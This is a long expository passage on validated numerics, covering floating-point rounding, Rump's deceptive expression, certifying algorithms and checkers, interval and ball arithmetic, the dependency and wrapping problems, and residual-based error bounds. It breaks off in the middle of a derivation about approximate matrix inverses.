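# Validated numerics: proven error bounds as certificates for numerical answers

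## Numerical answers, rounding and what a certificate adds

Validated numerics, also called verified computation or reliable computing, is the practice of computing a number together with a proven bound on its error. The result is an *enclosure*, an interval or region that provably contains the true value. Kashiwagi (2026), in *Verified Numerical Computation and kv Library*, illustrates the idea by contrasting the approximation π ≈ 3.14 with the correct statement that π lies between 3.14 and 3.15.

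Mathematicians need enclosures when a proof depends on a number that nobody can work out by hand. In *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018), the number theorist Harald Helfgott gives the value of one complicated integral as 0.009269, with an error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. James Maynard, another number theorist on the panel, sometimes has to show that a messy integral is less than 1, and he describes his own computations of this kind as non-rigorous and very difficult to referee.

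Ordinary numerical software returns a number without an error bound. The number is usually good, but nothing in the output distinguishes a wrong number from a right one. In a long review of verification methods, Rump (2010) quotes the numerical analyst William Kahan as saying that numerical errors are rare, "yet not rare enough to ignore them".

### Floating-point numbers

A computer stores each number in finite space, so it cannot represent most real numbers exactly. Double precision, the usual format under the IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic, gives each number 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for an exponent e and 52 for a fraction m. For ordinary values the bits stand for ±(1 + m) × 2^(e − 1023), which gives about 16 significant decimal digits. One third becomes 0.3333333333333333148…, and even 0.1 becomes 0.1000000000000000055…, because a tenth has no finite binary expansion. Kashiwagi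 cites an example from 25 February 1991, when a small error in how a computer represented a tenth of a second caused a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran to fail to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 soldiers.

IEEE 754 requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return, by default, the floating-point number nearest to the exact result. Just above 1, neighbouring doubles are 2⁻⁵² apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a result by at most half that gap, 2⁻⁵³. This number, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, is called the *unit roundoff*, u. It bounds the relative error of any single correctly rounded operation, unless the result is too large or too close to zero for the format.

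The gaps between doubles widen as the numbers grow. From 2⁵³ to 2⁵⁴ they are 2 wide, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two doubles, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 2⁵³. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result depends on the order of the operations, which an optimising compiler may change. Better hardware would not fix this, because, as Rump notes in *Theoretical and practical aspects of computer arithmetic*, under very general assumptions no arithmetic on a finite set of numbers can obey the associative or the distributive law.

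When the program rounded 2⁵³ + 1, it made a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶. The subtraction then removed everything except the error. Numerical analysts call this *cancellation*, and a standard bound shows why it does such damage. If a program adds n numbers p₁, …, pₙ one after another, the result differs from the exact sum by at most

(n − 1) · u · (|p₁| + … + |pₙ|).

The bound grows with the sizes of the terms, even when their sum is small. For the terms 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, the computed sum should have been 1, and the error bound is about 4, which is valid but larger than the correct answer.

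### Rump's expression

A cautious user might repeat a calculation with more digits and trust whatever stays the same. In 1983 Siegfried Rump constructed an expression that defeats this habit:

f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b), with a = 77617 and b = 33096.

On the IBM S/370 mainframes of the time, arithmetic with about 8, 17 and 34 decimal digits gave 1.172603, 1.1726039400531 and 1.172603940053178. Kashiwagi repeated the experiment in modern formats, with the terms grouped slightly differently.

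| Format | Significant bits | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 24 | 1.17260396… |
| Double precision | 53 | 1.1726039400531787 |
| Quadruple precision | 113 | 1.1726039400531786 |
| 150-bit arithmetic | 150 | −0.8273960599468214 |

The last line is correct, as some algebra confirms. The inputs satisfy a² = 5.5b² + 1 exactly, so the middle term, a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2), equals −5.5b⁸ − 333.75b⁶ − 2. The eighth and sixth powers cancel against the rest of the expression, which leaves f = a/(2b) − 2 = −54767/66192, or about −0.827396.

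The computer has to perform that cancellation on numbers near 7.9 × 10³⁶, where neighbouring doubles are about 1.2 × 10²¹ apart and neighbouring quadruple-precision numbers are 1024 apart. Rounding loses the −2 in either format, the large terms cancel to zero, and only a/(2b) = 1.1726… remains. Keeping the −2 takes about 123 bits of precision.

The order of operations matters here too. Cook (2019) evaluated the expression as Rump first wrote it on IEEE hardware and got −1.86 × 10³⁰ in single precision, −1.18 × 10²¹ in double and 1.1726 in quadruple. The double-precision answer is that large because the large terms differed by exactly one gap between neighbouring doubles. Such wide disagreement makes the problem easy to notice, so Loh and Walster (2002), in *Rump's Example Revisited*, rewrote the expression to restore the deceptive agreement under IEEE 754.

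Agreement between precisions does not prove that an answer is correct, because formats that all drop the same −2 will lead to the same number. Substituting an answer back into its equation doesn't help either if the check itself rounds. Kashiwagi gives a system of two linear equations whose true solution begins with x = 205,117,922. Ordinary elimination returns x ≈ 106,018,308, and when the computer substitutes this wrong solution into the equations, it finds a discrepancy of exactly zero. *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation* concludes that no automatic aid is foolproof and that only two or three are worth trying.

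### Which errors a proven bound covers

Rounding is only one source of error. A program that adds the first hundred terms of an infinite series makes a *truncation* error, and one that replaces a differential equation with equations for values on a grid makes a *discretisation* error. *Model* error occurs when the equation itself describes the world badly.

Rump's review describes a case in which rounding error is fully accounted for and the answer is still wrong. Emden's equation, −Δu = u² with u = 0 on the edge of a rectangle, models an actively heated metal band. It provably has a unique non-trivial solution, which is symmetric about the centre. Rump divided the sides of the rectangle into 64 and 32 intervals, computed a solution of the resulting grid equations and proved narrow bounds around it. The grid equations have exactly one solution within those bounds, so the certificate is valid.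 But that solution is plainly lopsided, so it cannot be near the symmetric solution of Emden's equation.

The errors a bound covers therefore depend on the *specification*, the exact statement of the problem. If the specification is the grid equations, Rump's bound is correct and covers only rounding. If it is the differential equation, a valid bound must also include the discretisation error, and methods for this exist. No bound on the solution covers how well the equation describes the metal band, which has to be established through physics and measurement.

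### Certificates and checkers

If a program has a bug, the enclosure it prints may be as wrong as any other output. A *certificate* is data supplied with an answer that lets a second program, the *checker*, confirm a claim about that answer without trusting whatever produced it.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, developed this into a general principle of software design. A certifying algorithm returns its output together with a certificate, which they also call a witness. Take the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105. An ordinary program returns 21. A certifying one returns 21 and the multipliers −2 and 5, and the checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that

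21 = (−2) × 252 + 5 × 105.

Any common divisor of 252 and 105 must divide the right-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21. The user does not need to know how the program found the multipliers, or why suitable multipliers always exist.

The case for certificates owes much to a bug in the software library LEDA. In 1991 the library gained a test for planarity, that is, for whether a network can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who ran the project, a crossing-free drawing of a network that the program had classified as non-planar. They needed some days to find the mistake. Later versions return evidence for either answer, giving an embedding for a planar network or a forbidden sub-network for a non-planar one. The planarity module has 900 lines of code and its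 checkers have 130. For another LEDA module, which finds largest matchings in networks, the counts are 280 and 26.

A numerical certificate can be just as small. Suppose that some program, of whatever quality, proposes 1.58 as the square root of 2.5. Since

|√2.5 − 1.58| = |2.5 − 1.58²| / (√2.5 + 1.58)

and √2.5 is larger than 1, the error is at most 0.0036/2.58, which is below 0.0015. The proposed root is all the evidence that the checker needs. It has to square, subtract and divide, and it has to round the final quotient upwards if it rounds at all.

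McConnell and colleagues require a certificate to be trivial to check as well as true, which rules out a checker that solves the whole problem again. They also require a simple proof that a valid certificate implies a correct answer, though they admit that "simple" is a matter of taste. A complete log of the computation fails this requirement, because it proves the answer only to someone who has already proved the program correct. They also prove that any deterministic program with a formal correctness proof can return certificates while increasing its running time by at most a constant factor (in a weaker sense if the program accepts only certain inputs). Their proof uses an artificial construction that bundles the program, the correctness proof and the log. The practical difficulty is finding natural certificates for problems whose programs nobody has proved correct.

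An accepted certificate still depends on trust. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the certificate to imply a true claim, including the checker and the mathematics behind it, the compiler and the processor. One version of the Pentium chip made division errors because its lookup table was incomplete, and a checker running on it could have made errors too. The trusted base also includes the specification and the input. If a checker for a sorting program tests only whether the output is in order, it will accept the list 1, 2, 3 for any input. It must also compare the output's elements with those of the original list, using a copy that the sorting program cannot alter.

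### Soundness and tightness

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. Kashiwagi's pair of equations shows that a checker is unsound if it accepts a solution of linear equations whenever the discrepancy computed in double precision is zero.

A sound bound can still be too wide to be useful. The interval [−10⁹, 10⁹] contains the value of Rump's expression, so a sound checker may accept it, but it does not determine the value's sign. A bound is *tight* if it is close to the true error or the true range. Soundness and tightness need to be measured separately, because a program that always returns an enormous interval would get full marks if only accepted enclosures were counted.

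Real methods can also produce enclosures that are correct but too wide to be useful, though in a milder form. For the equation x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0, the school formula in double precision gives the root nearer zero as −0.745 × 10⁻⁸, but the correct value is −1.000 × 10⁻⁸. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with intervals instead of single numbers, turns the same formula into the enclosure [−1.491, −0.745] × 10⁻⁸. This enclosure contains the root but is too wide to give even one reliable digit. An algebraically equivalent formula that avoids the cancellation gives a narrow enclosure. Rump warns against taking the wide enclosure as a sign that the problem itself is sensitive, since the width may come from the method.

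Error analysis by hand can also give loose bounds. In 1947 John von Neumann and Hermann Goldstine concluded that a standard matrix factorisation in 24-bit arithmetic may be reliable up to dimension 9. Rump calls their analysis correct but far too pessimistic. A later theorem bases its bound on the computed factorisation of the particular matrix and works in double precision for dimensions in the tens of thousands.

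### Enclosures and statistical error bars

An enclosure looks like a statistical error bar on the page, but it carries a different guarantee. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples if its assumptions hold, which doesn't guarantee that any particular interval contains the true value.

Conformal prediction, a popular way to attach intervals to a trained model's outputs, is similar in this respect. The user sets aside, say, 99 examples with known answers, records the model's error on each, and takes the 90th smallest error as the half-width for the next prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, the interval contains the true answer with a probability of at least 90%. The method is attractive because it needs no knowledge of how the model works. But the 90% is an average over cases, so the intervals may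 miss the true answer on nearly every case of some rare and difficult kind and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds once the new cases differ systematically from the old ones.

Numerical analysts also use statistical tools, such as methods that estimate rounding error from randomised runs. Rump distinguishes all of these sharply from verification, including a linear solver that proved reliable in millions of examples, because none is guaranteed to be right every time. He compares them to Goldbach's conjecture, which no mathematician would regard as settled even though trillions of tests have found no counterexample. Verification methods provide a stronger guarantee, but in exchange they sometimes return no result.

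A checker can use randomness and still give a guarantee for each case, rather than an average over cases. McConnell and colleagues describe a test by Freivalds for whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, where entries are 0 or 1 and arithmetic is modulo 2. The checker draws a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes much less computation than multiplying A and B. If C is wrong, each draw detects the error with probability at least one half, so thirty independent draws leave less than one chance in a billion of accepting it. Because the randomness comes only from the checker's draws, this bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one that an adversary prepared in advance.

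These schemes work the same way regardless of who or what wrote the answer. McConnell and colleagues had remote servers and closed-source programs in mind, but the answer could also come from a neural network or from a solver written by one. The model or solver would need to output evidence that a simple checker can confirm, along with the number itself. Researchers have already trained small "self-proving" models to do this for greatest common divisors, where the evidence is a pair of integers. For Emden's equation, the evidence would have to bound the discretisation error as well as the rounding error, and the checker would need to verify it without rounding errors of its own.

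## Theory of interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is the usual way to protect a checker from its own rounding errors. The checker works with intervals that contain the exact values. In every operation, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the resulting interval still contains the exact result.

### The four operations

For two intervals X = [a, b] and Y = [c, d], the rules are:

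- X + Y = [a + c, b + d]
- X − Y = [a − d, b − c]
- X × Y = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]
- X ÷ Y = X × [1/d, 1/c], provided that Y does not contain 0.

Each rule gives exactly the set of results that numbers from X and Y can produce. A difference x − y is smallest when x is as small and y as large as possible, so subtraction combines the lower endpoint of one interval with the upper endpoint of the other. A product xy is linear in x when y is fixed, and in y when x is fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur at endpoints of X and Y.

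Some familiar laws of algebra, such as the distributive law, fail in interval arithmetic. Gómez-Serrano (2018), in *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE*, computes [3, 4] × ([1, 2] + [−1, 1]) = [0, 12], whereas multiplying out the bracket first gives [−1, 12]. Multiplying out often gives a wider interval and never a narrower one.

### Outward rounding

The exact endpoints are usually not floating-point numbers. Besides rounding to nearest, IEEE 754 provides modes that always round down or always round up. An interval program computes lower endpoints in the first mode and upper endpoints in the second. This is called *outward rounding*. In arithmetic with three decimal digits, 1 ÷ 3 becomes [0.333, 0.334], and multiplying by 3 gives [0.999, 1.01]. Ordinary rounding would have given 0.999, with no sign of an error. Outward rounding can lose very little accuracy. When Kashiwagi adds 1 + 1/2 + … +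 1/1000 in double-precision intervals, the enclosure is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ wide.

The protection has to cover every step, including the conversion of constants. The compiler replaces the constant 0.1 with the nearest double before any interval operation runs, and an interval built from that double alone does not contain one tenth. Rump's INTLAB, an interval toolbox for MATLAB, avoids this by accepting '0.1' as text and converting it with outward rounding. Kashiwagi warns that an optimising compiler may also reorder operations and run some of them in the wrong rounding mode. Library functions such as sine and logarithm come with no accuracy guarantee, so Kashiwagi builds his own versions from the four arithmetic operations and the square root.

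### The inclusion theorem

Let f(x₁, …, xₖ) be an expression built from the four arithmetic operations, and let F be the same expression with every operation replaced by its interval version. By the inclusion theorem, f(x₁, …, xₖ) lies in F(X₁, …, Xₖ) if each xᵢ lies in the interval Xᵢ and F never divides by an interval containing 0.

The proof is by induction on the operations in the computation. Every input lies in its interval. Suppose that every intermediate result so far does too, and that the next operation combines two numbers u and v from intervals U and V. By definition, the interval operation returns a set that contains the result for u and v, and outward rounding can only enlarge that set. The new result therefore lies in its interval, and by induction so does the final result, f. The same argument covers the square root, the sine and any other function with a correct interval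 version.

Jeannerod and Revol, in *Floating Point Arithmetic and Rounding Error Analysis*, call this inclusion property the fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic, or "Thou shalt not lie". If the inputs are single numbers, F bounds the rounding error, and if they are wide intervals, F bounds the values of f at infinitely many points in one evaluation, which sampling cannot do.

To prove that f is smaller than g on [0, 1], for example, a program evaluates both over the whole interval. If the enclosure of f lies entirely below that of g, the proof is complete. If the two overlap, the program halves the interval and tries again on each half. Helfgott describes this procedure in the panel report by Davenport and colleagues. He notes that it runs into difficulty near points where f and g are equal, and that comparing derivatives there usually helps.

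Range bounds also handle truncation error. The trapezoid rule with four pieces gives about 1.7272 for the integral of eˣ from 0 to 1. By a textbook formula, this is too large by (1/12) × (1/16) × the second derivative of eˣ at some unknown point of [0, 1]. The second derivative lies between 1 and e on the whole interval, so the error can be bounded without knowing the point. Gómez-Serrano subtracts the resulting error interval from the trapezoid value and obtains an enclosure of roughly [1.7126, 1.7223], which contains the true value, e − 1 ≈ 1.7183.

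### Sunaga, Moore and IEEE 1788

Several authors defined interval operations between 1931 and 1956, but according to Rump they did not round the endpoints properly and had no applications. He credits the modern subject to Teruo Sunaga, whose master's thesis, finished at the University of Tokyo on 29 February 1956, contained the inclusion theorem, outward rounding, subdivision and an interval form of Newton's method. But the thesis was handwritten in Japanese, and its 1958 English summary appeared in an obscure journal. Ramon Moore rediscovered much of this work. By his own account, he conceived of interval arithmetic in the spring of 1958, and his 1962 doctoral thesis and 1966 book popularized it.

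Later libraries used different conventions, particularly for operations outside a function's domain. A working group began developing a common standard in October 2008, and it was published as IEEE 1788 in 2015. In the standard's main version, the square root of [−1, 4] is [0, 2], because negative numbers have no real square root and are ignored. The standard also defines "decorations", labels attached to an interval that record whether the function was defined and continuous over the whole input. A program needs this information before applying a theorem about continuous functions, since the interval [0, 2] alone does not show that part of the input was invalid.

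### Ball arithmetic

*Ball arithmetic* stores an interval as a midpoint and a radius, m ± r. The product of two balls is

(m ± r)(n ± s) = mn ± (|m|s + |n|r + rs),

with the rounding error of mn added to the radius. The midpoint may need thousands of digits, but a few digits are enough for the radius as long as the program rounds it up. At high precision a ball therefore costs little more than a single number, while an interval with two endpoints costs about twice as much. Fredrik Johansson's library Arb, now part of the number-theory library FLINT, works in this way. Helfgott used it for the integral he quotes as 0.009269, after e-mailing Johansson, editing the code he sent back and running it overnight.

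Balls are less suitable for wide ranges. The interval product [1, 3] × [1, 3] is [1, 9], but in ball form (2 ± 1)(2 ± 1) = 4 ± 5, or [−1, 9], which no longer proves that the result is positive. The difference is negligible when the radii are as small as a rounding error.

### The dependency problem

The inclusion theorem guarantees that an enclosure is correct, but not that it is tight. For example, the function f(x) = x(1 − x) has range [0, 1/4] on [0, 1]. With X = [0, 1], the interval 1 − X is also [0, 1], so X × (1 − X) = [0, 1], which is four times too wide. The upper end comes from 1 × 1, which would require x to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second. This overestimate occurs because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, which is known as the *dependency problem*. For the same reason, X − X evaluates to [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0.

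Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate a function's range even when the input interval is narrow. In *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation*, Kahan evaluates 4x(1 − x) for x within h of 1/2, where h is at most 2⁻²⁰. The enclosure has width 8h, but the true range has width 4h², so the enclosure is at least two million times too wide. Its upper end also exceeds 1, which the function never does, so a program that then takes the arccosine fails.

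If every variable occurs only once in an expression, direct evaluation gives the exact range, apart from rounding. Completing the square puts x(1 − x) in this form, as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)². Over [0, 1], x − 1/2 has range [−1/2, 1/2], its square has range [0, 1/4], and the result is the true range, [0, 1/4]. The program must treat squaring as a single operation. If it instead multiplies x − 1/2 by itself as though the two factors were independent, it gets [−1/4, 1/4] for the square and [0, 1/2] for the result.

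Rump knows of no general method for finding the best form, and a form that works well for some values of x may work badly for others. Near x = 0, the completed square subtracts two numbers close to 1/4, so the rounding error can be much larger than the function's value. For his version of the function, Kahan uses different formulas near 0, near 1 and in between.

Splitting the domain works more generally. Cut [0, 1] into n equal pieces, with n even. On the piece from k/n to (k + 1)/n, direct evaluation gives the upper bound

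(k + 1)/n × (1 − k/n) = (k + 1)(n − k)/n².

This is largest on the two pieces that meet at 1/2, where k is n/2 − 1 or n/2, and its value there is 1/4 + 1/(2n). The lower bound is 0, so the enclosure of the whole range is [0, 1/4 + 1/(2n)]. This enclosure shrinks to the true range as n grows, but slowly, since each further correct decimal digit takes ten times as many pieces.

### Mean-value and Taylor forms

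Derivatives speed this up. By the mean value theorem, f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c) for some point ξ between x and c. If c is the midpoint of X, every value of f on X therefore lies in

f(c) + f′(X) × (X − c),

where f′(X) is any enclosure of the derivative over X. A program can compute that enclosure by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain and product rules to numbers or intervals as the computation proceeds and never writes out a formula for f′. The unknown ξ now affects only the slope, and the slope is multiplied by X − c, which is small if X is narrow.

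A second-order Taylor form also uses f′(c) and an enclosure of the second derivative. For x(1 − x), it is f(c) + (1 − 2c)(x − c) − (x − c)². With n equal pieces (n even), the upper bound is 1/4 + 1/(2n) for direct evaluation, 1/4 + 3/(4n²) for the mean-value form, and 1/4 + 1/(4n²) for the Taylor form.

| Pieces | Direct evaluation | Mean-value form | Second-order Taylor form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.3125 |
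| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2575 | 0.2525 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.250075 | 0.250025 |
| 1000 | 0.2505 | 0.25000075 | 0.25000025 |

Ten times as many pieces now give two more correct digits. This advantage requires narrow pieces. On the whole of [0, 1], the mean-value form gives [−1/4, 3/4], which is no narrower than the direct enclosure. A good program computes both enclosures and keeps their intersection.

Completing the square removed the dependency from x(1 − x), but no such algebra works for x − arctan x. Solovyev and Hales use this function in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* (2013) to explain how they check inequalities for the proof of the Kepler conjecture. On [0, 1], direct evaluation gives [−π/4, 1], which does not prove that the function stays below 1. Their second-order bound around x = 0.5 proves that it stays below 0.4, without subdividing the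 interval.

Derivatives help in another way too. If the enclosure of f′ over a piece excludes 0, the function only rises or only falls there, so its extreme values are at the ends of the piece. Rump tests this on

g(x) = sinh(2x²/√(cosh x) − x) − arctan(4x + 1) + 1

for x between 0 and 4. The largest value of g is about 6.72, but a single interval evaluation gives an upper bound of about 3.9 × 10¹³, because the hyperbolic sine magnifies an overestimate in its argument. Repeated halving combined with the derivative test brings the bound down to 6.83 after 159 function evaluations.

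*Affine arithmetic* reduces the dependency problem by recording how quantities are related. It writes each quantity as x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ, where the ε's are unknown numbers between −1 and 1, and two quantities that share an ε are related. For x in [0, 1], x is 1/2 + ε₁/2 and 1 − x is 1/2 − ε₁/2. When the program multiplies them, the ε₁ terms cancel, leaving 1/4 − ε₁²/4. The usual rule replaces −ε₁²/4 with ε₂/4, where ε₂ is a new unknown. The resulting enclosure is [0, 1/2], half as wide as the [0, 1] that ordinary interval arithmetic gives. Every nonlinear operation adds another ε, so long computations become slow unless the program merges some of the ε terms.

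### The wrapping effect

With several variables, an enclosure can also be too wide because of its shape. A list of intervals, one for each coordinate, describes an upright box. Suppose a computation rotates an upright square of side s by 45 degrees. The result is a diamond whose horizontal and vertical diagonals have length s√2, so the smallest upright square that contains it has side s√2.

If the program discards the diamond and rotates the new square, the side grows by a factor of √2 again. Eight steps make one full turn, which returns the true set to where it started but makes the enclosure's side (√2)⁸ = 16 times longer. After ten full turns the factor is 16¹⁰, about 10¹², although the rotations stretch nothing and the arithmetic is exact. This growth, called the *wrapping effect*, matters most for differential equations, where a solver computes an enclosure at one time, uses it as the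 starting set for the next time step and repeats this thousands of times.

An obvious remedy is to allow slanted shapes, and in the 1960s Fritz Krückeberg replaced boxes with parallelepipeds. Kahan explains that this often fails because motion such as a planet's orbit stretches almost any small parallelepiped into a needle. When the program encloses the needle plus a tiny error in a slightly thicker needle of the same kind, the new needle has to extend far beyond the ends of the old one. In 1968 Kahan instead used ellipsoids, which have no sharp corners. The excess then grew roughly like the square root of the number of operations, not exponentially, as long as the error bounds stayed small.

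Rudolf Lohner's method, developed in the 1980s, avoids needle-shaped enclosures by describing the set as a box in its own coordinate system, with axes that stay perpendicular. At each time step, the method applies the motion to the axes, uses a standard matrix factorisation (QR) to make the results perpendicular, and encloses the set in a box along these new axes. In the example of the square, the axes turn by 45 degrees at each step and the side length stays the same, apart from rounding.

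No convex shape can fully solve the problem. A planet slightly closer to its star orbits slightly faster, so a round cloud of possible positions bends into a banana shape. A convex enclosure of that shape includes points closer to the star than any true position. Those points move too fast and exaggerate the bend on the next orbit. According to Kahan, the enclosure eventually surrounds the star itself and the bounds grow rapidly.

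*Taylor models* can follow a curved set. A Taylor model is a polynomial P together with an interval Δ that bounds the difference between P and the true function. In a differential equation, P gives the present position in terms of the starting position. Eight rotations by 45 degrees bring P back to where it began, so only rounding errors enter Δ. Terms of higher degree can describe the banana-shaped set. Δ is still an upright box subject to wrapping, but it starts out very small. However, P can be large. A polynomial of degree 10 in six variables can have 8,008 coefficients.

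### Complexity and running time

No method computes exact ranges quickly in every case, unless an unexpected discovery overturns a basic belief of computer science. Computing the exact range of a polynomial over a box is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast general algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of problems that are widely believed to have none. One of these is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₖ can be split into two groups with equal sums. Consider

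p = (a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ)² + (1 − x₁²) + … + (1 − xₖ²)

with every xᵢ between −1 and 1. None of the terms is negative, so p is 0 only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1 and the signed sum of the aᵢ is 0. The signs then split the list into two equal groups. The minimum of p is therefore 0 exactly when such a split exists. Each variable occurs only twice in p, whereas direct evaluation is exact if each occurs once.

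This result limits how tight an enclosure a fast computation can guarantee. It does not affect soundness, and evaluating p once is enough to get a wide enclosure.

Subdivision has the same limitation. Cutting every side of a box into ten pieces gives 100 boxes in two dimensions, a million in six and 10²⁰ in twenty. Programs that split only where the bounds are too wide need far fewer boxes in practice, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

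Interval arithmetic also slows down simple computations. Helfgott estimates, very roughly, that a procedure written with a good interval package takes about eight times as long as the same procedure without intervals. He considers this the main drawback of the method, but he still checked an inequality for all x up to 10¹⁴ in a couple of weeks on an ordinary PC. The slowdown can be smaller for matrix computations. A program can enclose the product of two matrices of floating-point numbers by using fast library routines to compute the whole product twice, once rounding down and once rounding up.

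### The pessimism objection

Many numerical analysts also distrusted interval arithmetic because the obvious way to use it, replacing every number in a working program with an interval, often produces bounds too wide to be useful. Rump demonstrates this with Newton's method for √2, which repeatedly replaces x with x − (x² − 2)/(2x). Five steps from 1 in ordinary arithmetic give 16 correct digits, but five steps from [1.4, 1.5] in naive interval arithmetic give [−12.2, 8.5]. Subtracting intervals adds their widths, so a step can never produce an interval narrower than the one it started from. Rump also argues that naive interval elimination for linear equations fails even on small random matrices that ordinary elimination handles without trouble.

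James Wilkinson, who founded much of modern error analysis, and Kahan both made this objection. Kahan writes that interval arithmetic overestimates errors "too often so extravagantly as to undermine its own credibility". He still values it for locating roots and extreme values and for handling manufacturing tolerances, but he objects to using it without analysing the problem first.

Wilkinson's alternative was *backward error analysis*. *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems* (Rump, 1999) starts with the usual distinction between forward analysis, which bounds the distance from the computed answer to the true one, and backward analysis, which measures how much the problem would have to change for the computed answer to be exactly right. For linear equations, standard elimination nearly always returns the exact solution of a system whose coefficients differ from the given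 ones by a few rounding errors. If the coefficients came from measurements accurate to four digits, a change in the sixteenth digit hardly matters. The analysis is done once for the algorithm, so it doesn't slow the program down. It also explains why naive interval arithmetic gives such pessimistic bounds here. The many rounding errors act together like one small change to the input, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that connection.

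To turn a backward error into an error in the answer, the user multiplies it by the *condition number*, which measures how strongly the solution changes when the input changes. In Kashiwagi's pair of equations, a wrong solution left a computed discrepancy of zero. That solution exactly solves a system that differs from the given one by a few parts in 10¹⁶, but the condition number is about 10¹⁷, which allows the true solution to be as far away as it is. Software usually estimates condition numbers without proving a bound on them, so the resulting error estimate is not a certificate.

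Analysts can also prove forward bounds before a program runs. This avoids the extra computation that intervals require at run time, but as Helfgott points out, it takes human time outside a small set of well-studied tasks and adds another chance of human error. Tools such as Gappa and FPTaylor can do some of this work automatically and produce formal proofs. In 2018, however, none of them could handle a loop in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so they could not be used for much of number theory.

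Worst-case bounds may be pessimistic because rounding errors tend to cancel. Nicholas Higham and Théo Mary showed in 2019 that if the rounding errors are independent and average to zero, the factor n in a standard bound for n operations can be replaced, with high probability, by a modest multiple of √n. For a million operations in double precision, this reduces the relative bound from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻¹³, before the multiple is applied. The gain is more important in 16-bit arithmetic, where the worst-case bound is useless beyond about two thousand operations.

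The assumption behind probabilistic error bounds can fail, though. Since 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³ in double precision, a program that starts at 2⁵³ and adds 1 a million times still has 2⁵³ at the end. Every rounding error goes in the same direction, so the total error is a million. This is the largest error the worst-case bound allows, and about a thousand times what a √n rule suggests. A probabilistic bound therefore describes typical errors but can't certify a particular result.

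### Verifying an answer instead of recomputing it

Rump accepts much of the criticism and blames the poor reputation of intervals partly on enthusiasts who oversold them. His rule of thumb is that replacing real operations with floating-point ones will often work, but replacing them with interval ones probably won't. He recommends that a program first find an approximate answer by ordinary methods and use intervals only to check it. In 1971, Wilkinson similarly advised delaying the use of interval arithmetic as long as possible in algebraic computations.

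The square root of 2 shows how much difference this makes. Let r be the double nearest to √2, about 1.4142135623730951, which any ordinary program can compute. Evaluating r² − 2 with outward rounding gives an interval from 0 to about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing by r + √2, which is larger than 2.8, shows that r exceeds √2 by at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Naive interval iteration ended with an enclosure of √2 more than 20 wide. The check avoids that growth because it evaluates the original equation at a single number, so no width carries over from earlier steps. Most equations have no such convenient formula for the error, but a fixed-point test on a small interval around the approximate answer can prove that the interval contains a true solution.

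## Theory of checking one computed answer

The obvious way to check a proposed solution is to substitute it into the equation. For linear equations Ax = b and a proposed solution x̂, what remains is the *residual*, r = b − Ax̂. The true solution has residual zero, so a tiny residual looks like good evidence. Kahan (1966), in *Numerical Linear Algebra*, gives two equations for which it is worthless:

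0.2161x + 0.1441y = 0.1440

1.2969x + 0.8648y = 0.8642

The pair (0.9911, −0.4870) leaves residuals of −10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸. No pair with four decimals leaves a smaller residual unless it solves the equations exactly. The exact solution is (2, −2), so the proposed answer has no correct digit. In the pair of equations from Kashiwagi, rounding hid a nonzero residual. Here the residuals are exact, so more careful substitution would not reveal the error.

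The error e = x − x̂ satisfies Ae = r, because Ax = b. The error is therefore the inverse of A multiplied by the residual. The rows of the inverse are (−86,480,000, 14,410,000) and (129,690,000, −21,610,000). Multiplying it by r gives e = (1.0089, −1.5130), which is exactly the difference between (2, −2) and the proposed answer. The inverse has large entries because the two rows of A are almost proportional. The condition number of A is about 2 × 10⁸.

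Kahan warns that if the coefficients of such a system came from measurements rounded to four decimals, the rounding would be about 10,000 times larger than the distance from A to the nearest singular matrix (one without an inverse). A proven bound for the equations as written would not cover the equations that the measurements were meant to describe.

Larger systems behave the same way. *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system* gives five equations with coefficients between 1/2 and 1/10 and a proposed solution that misses every right-hand side by only 0.00001. The solution's third entry is −12.4152, but the correct value is 2.52.

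### A bound from an approximate inverse

A computer can rarely invert a matrix exactly, but an approximate inverse R is enough. Multiplying Ae = r by R and rearranging gives

e = Rr + (I − RA)e,

where I is the identity matrix. Let ‖v‖ be the largest absolute value among the entries of a vector v, and ‖M‖ the largest sum of absolute values along a row of a matrix M. Then ‖Mv‖ ≤ ‖M‖ ‖v‖, so

‖e‖ ≤ ‖Rr‖ + ‖I − RA‖ ‖e‖.

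If ‖I − RA‖ is less than 1, moving the last term to the left-hand side and dividing gives

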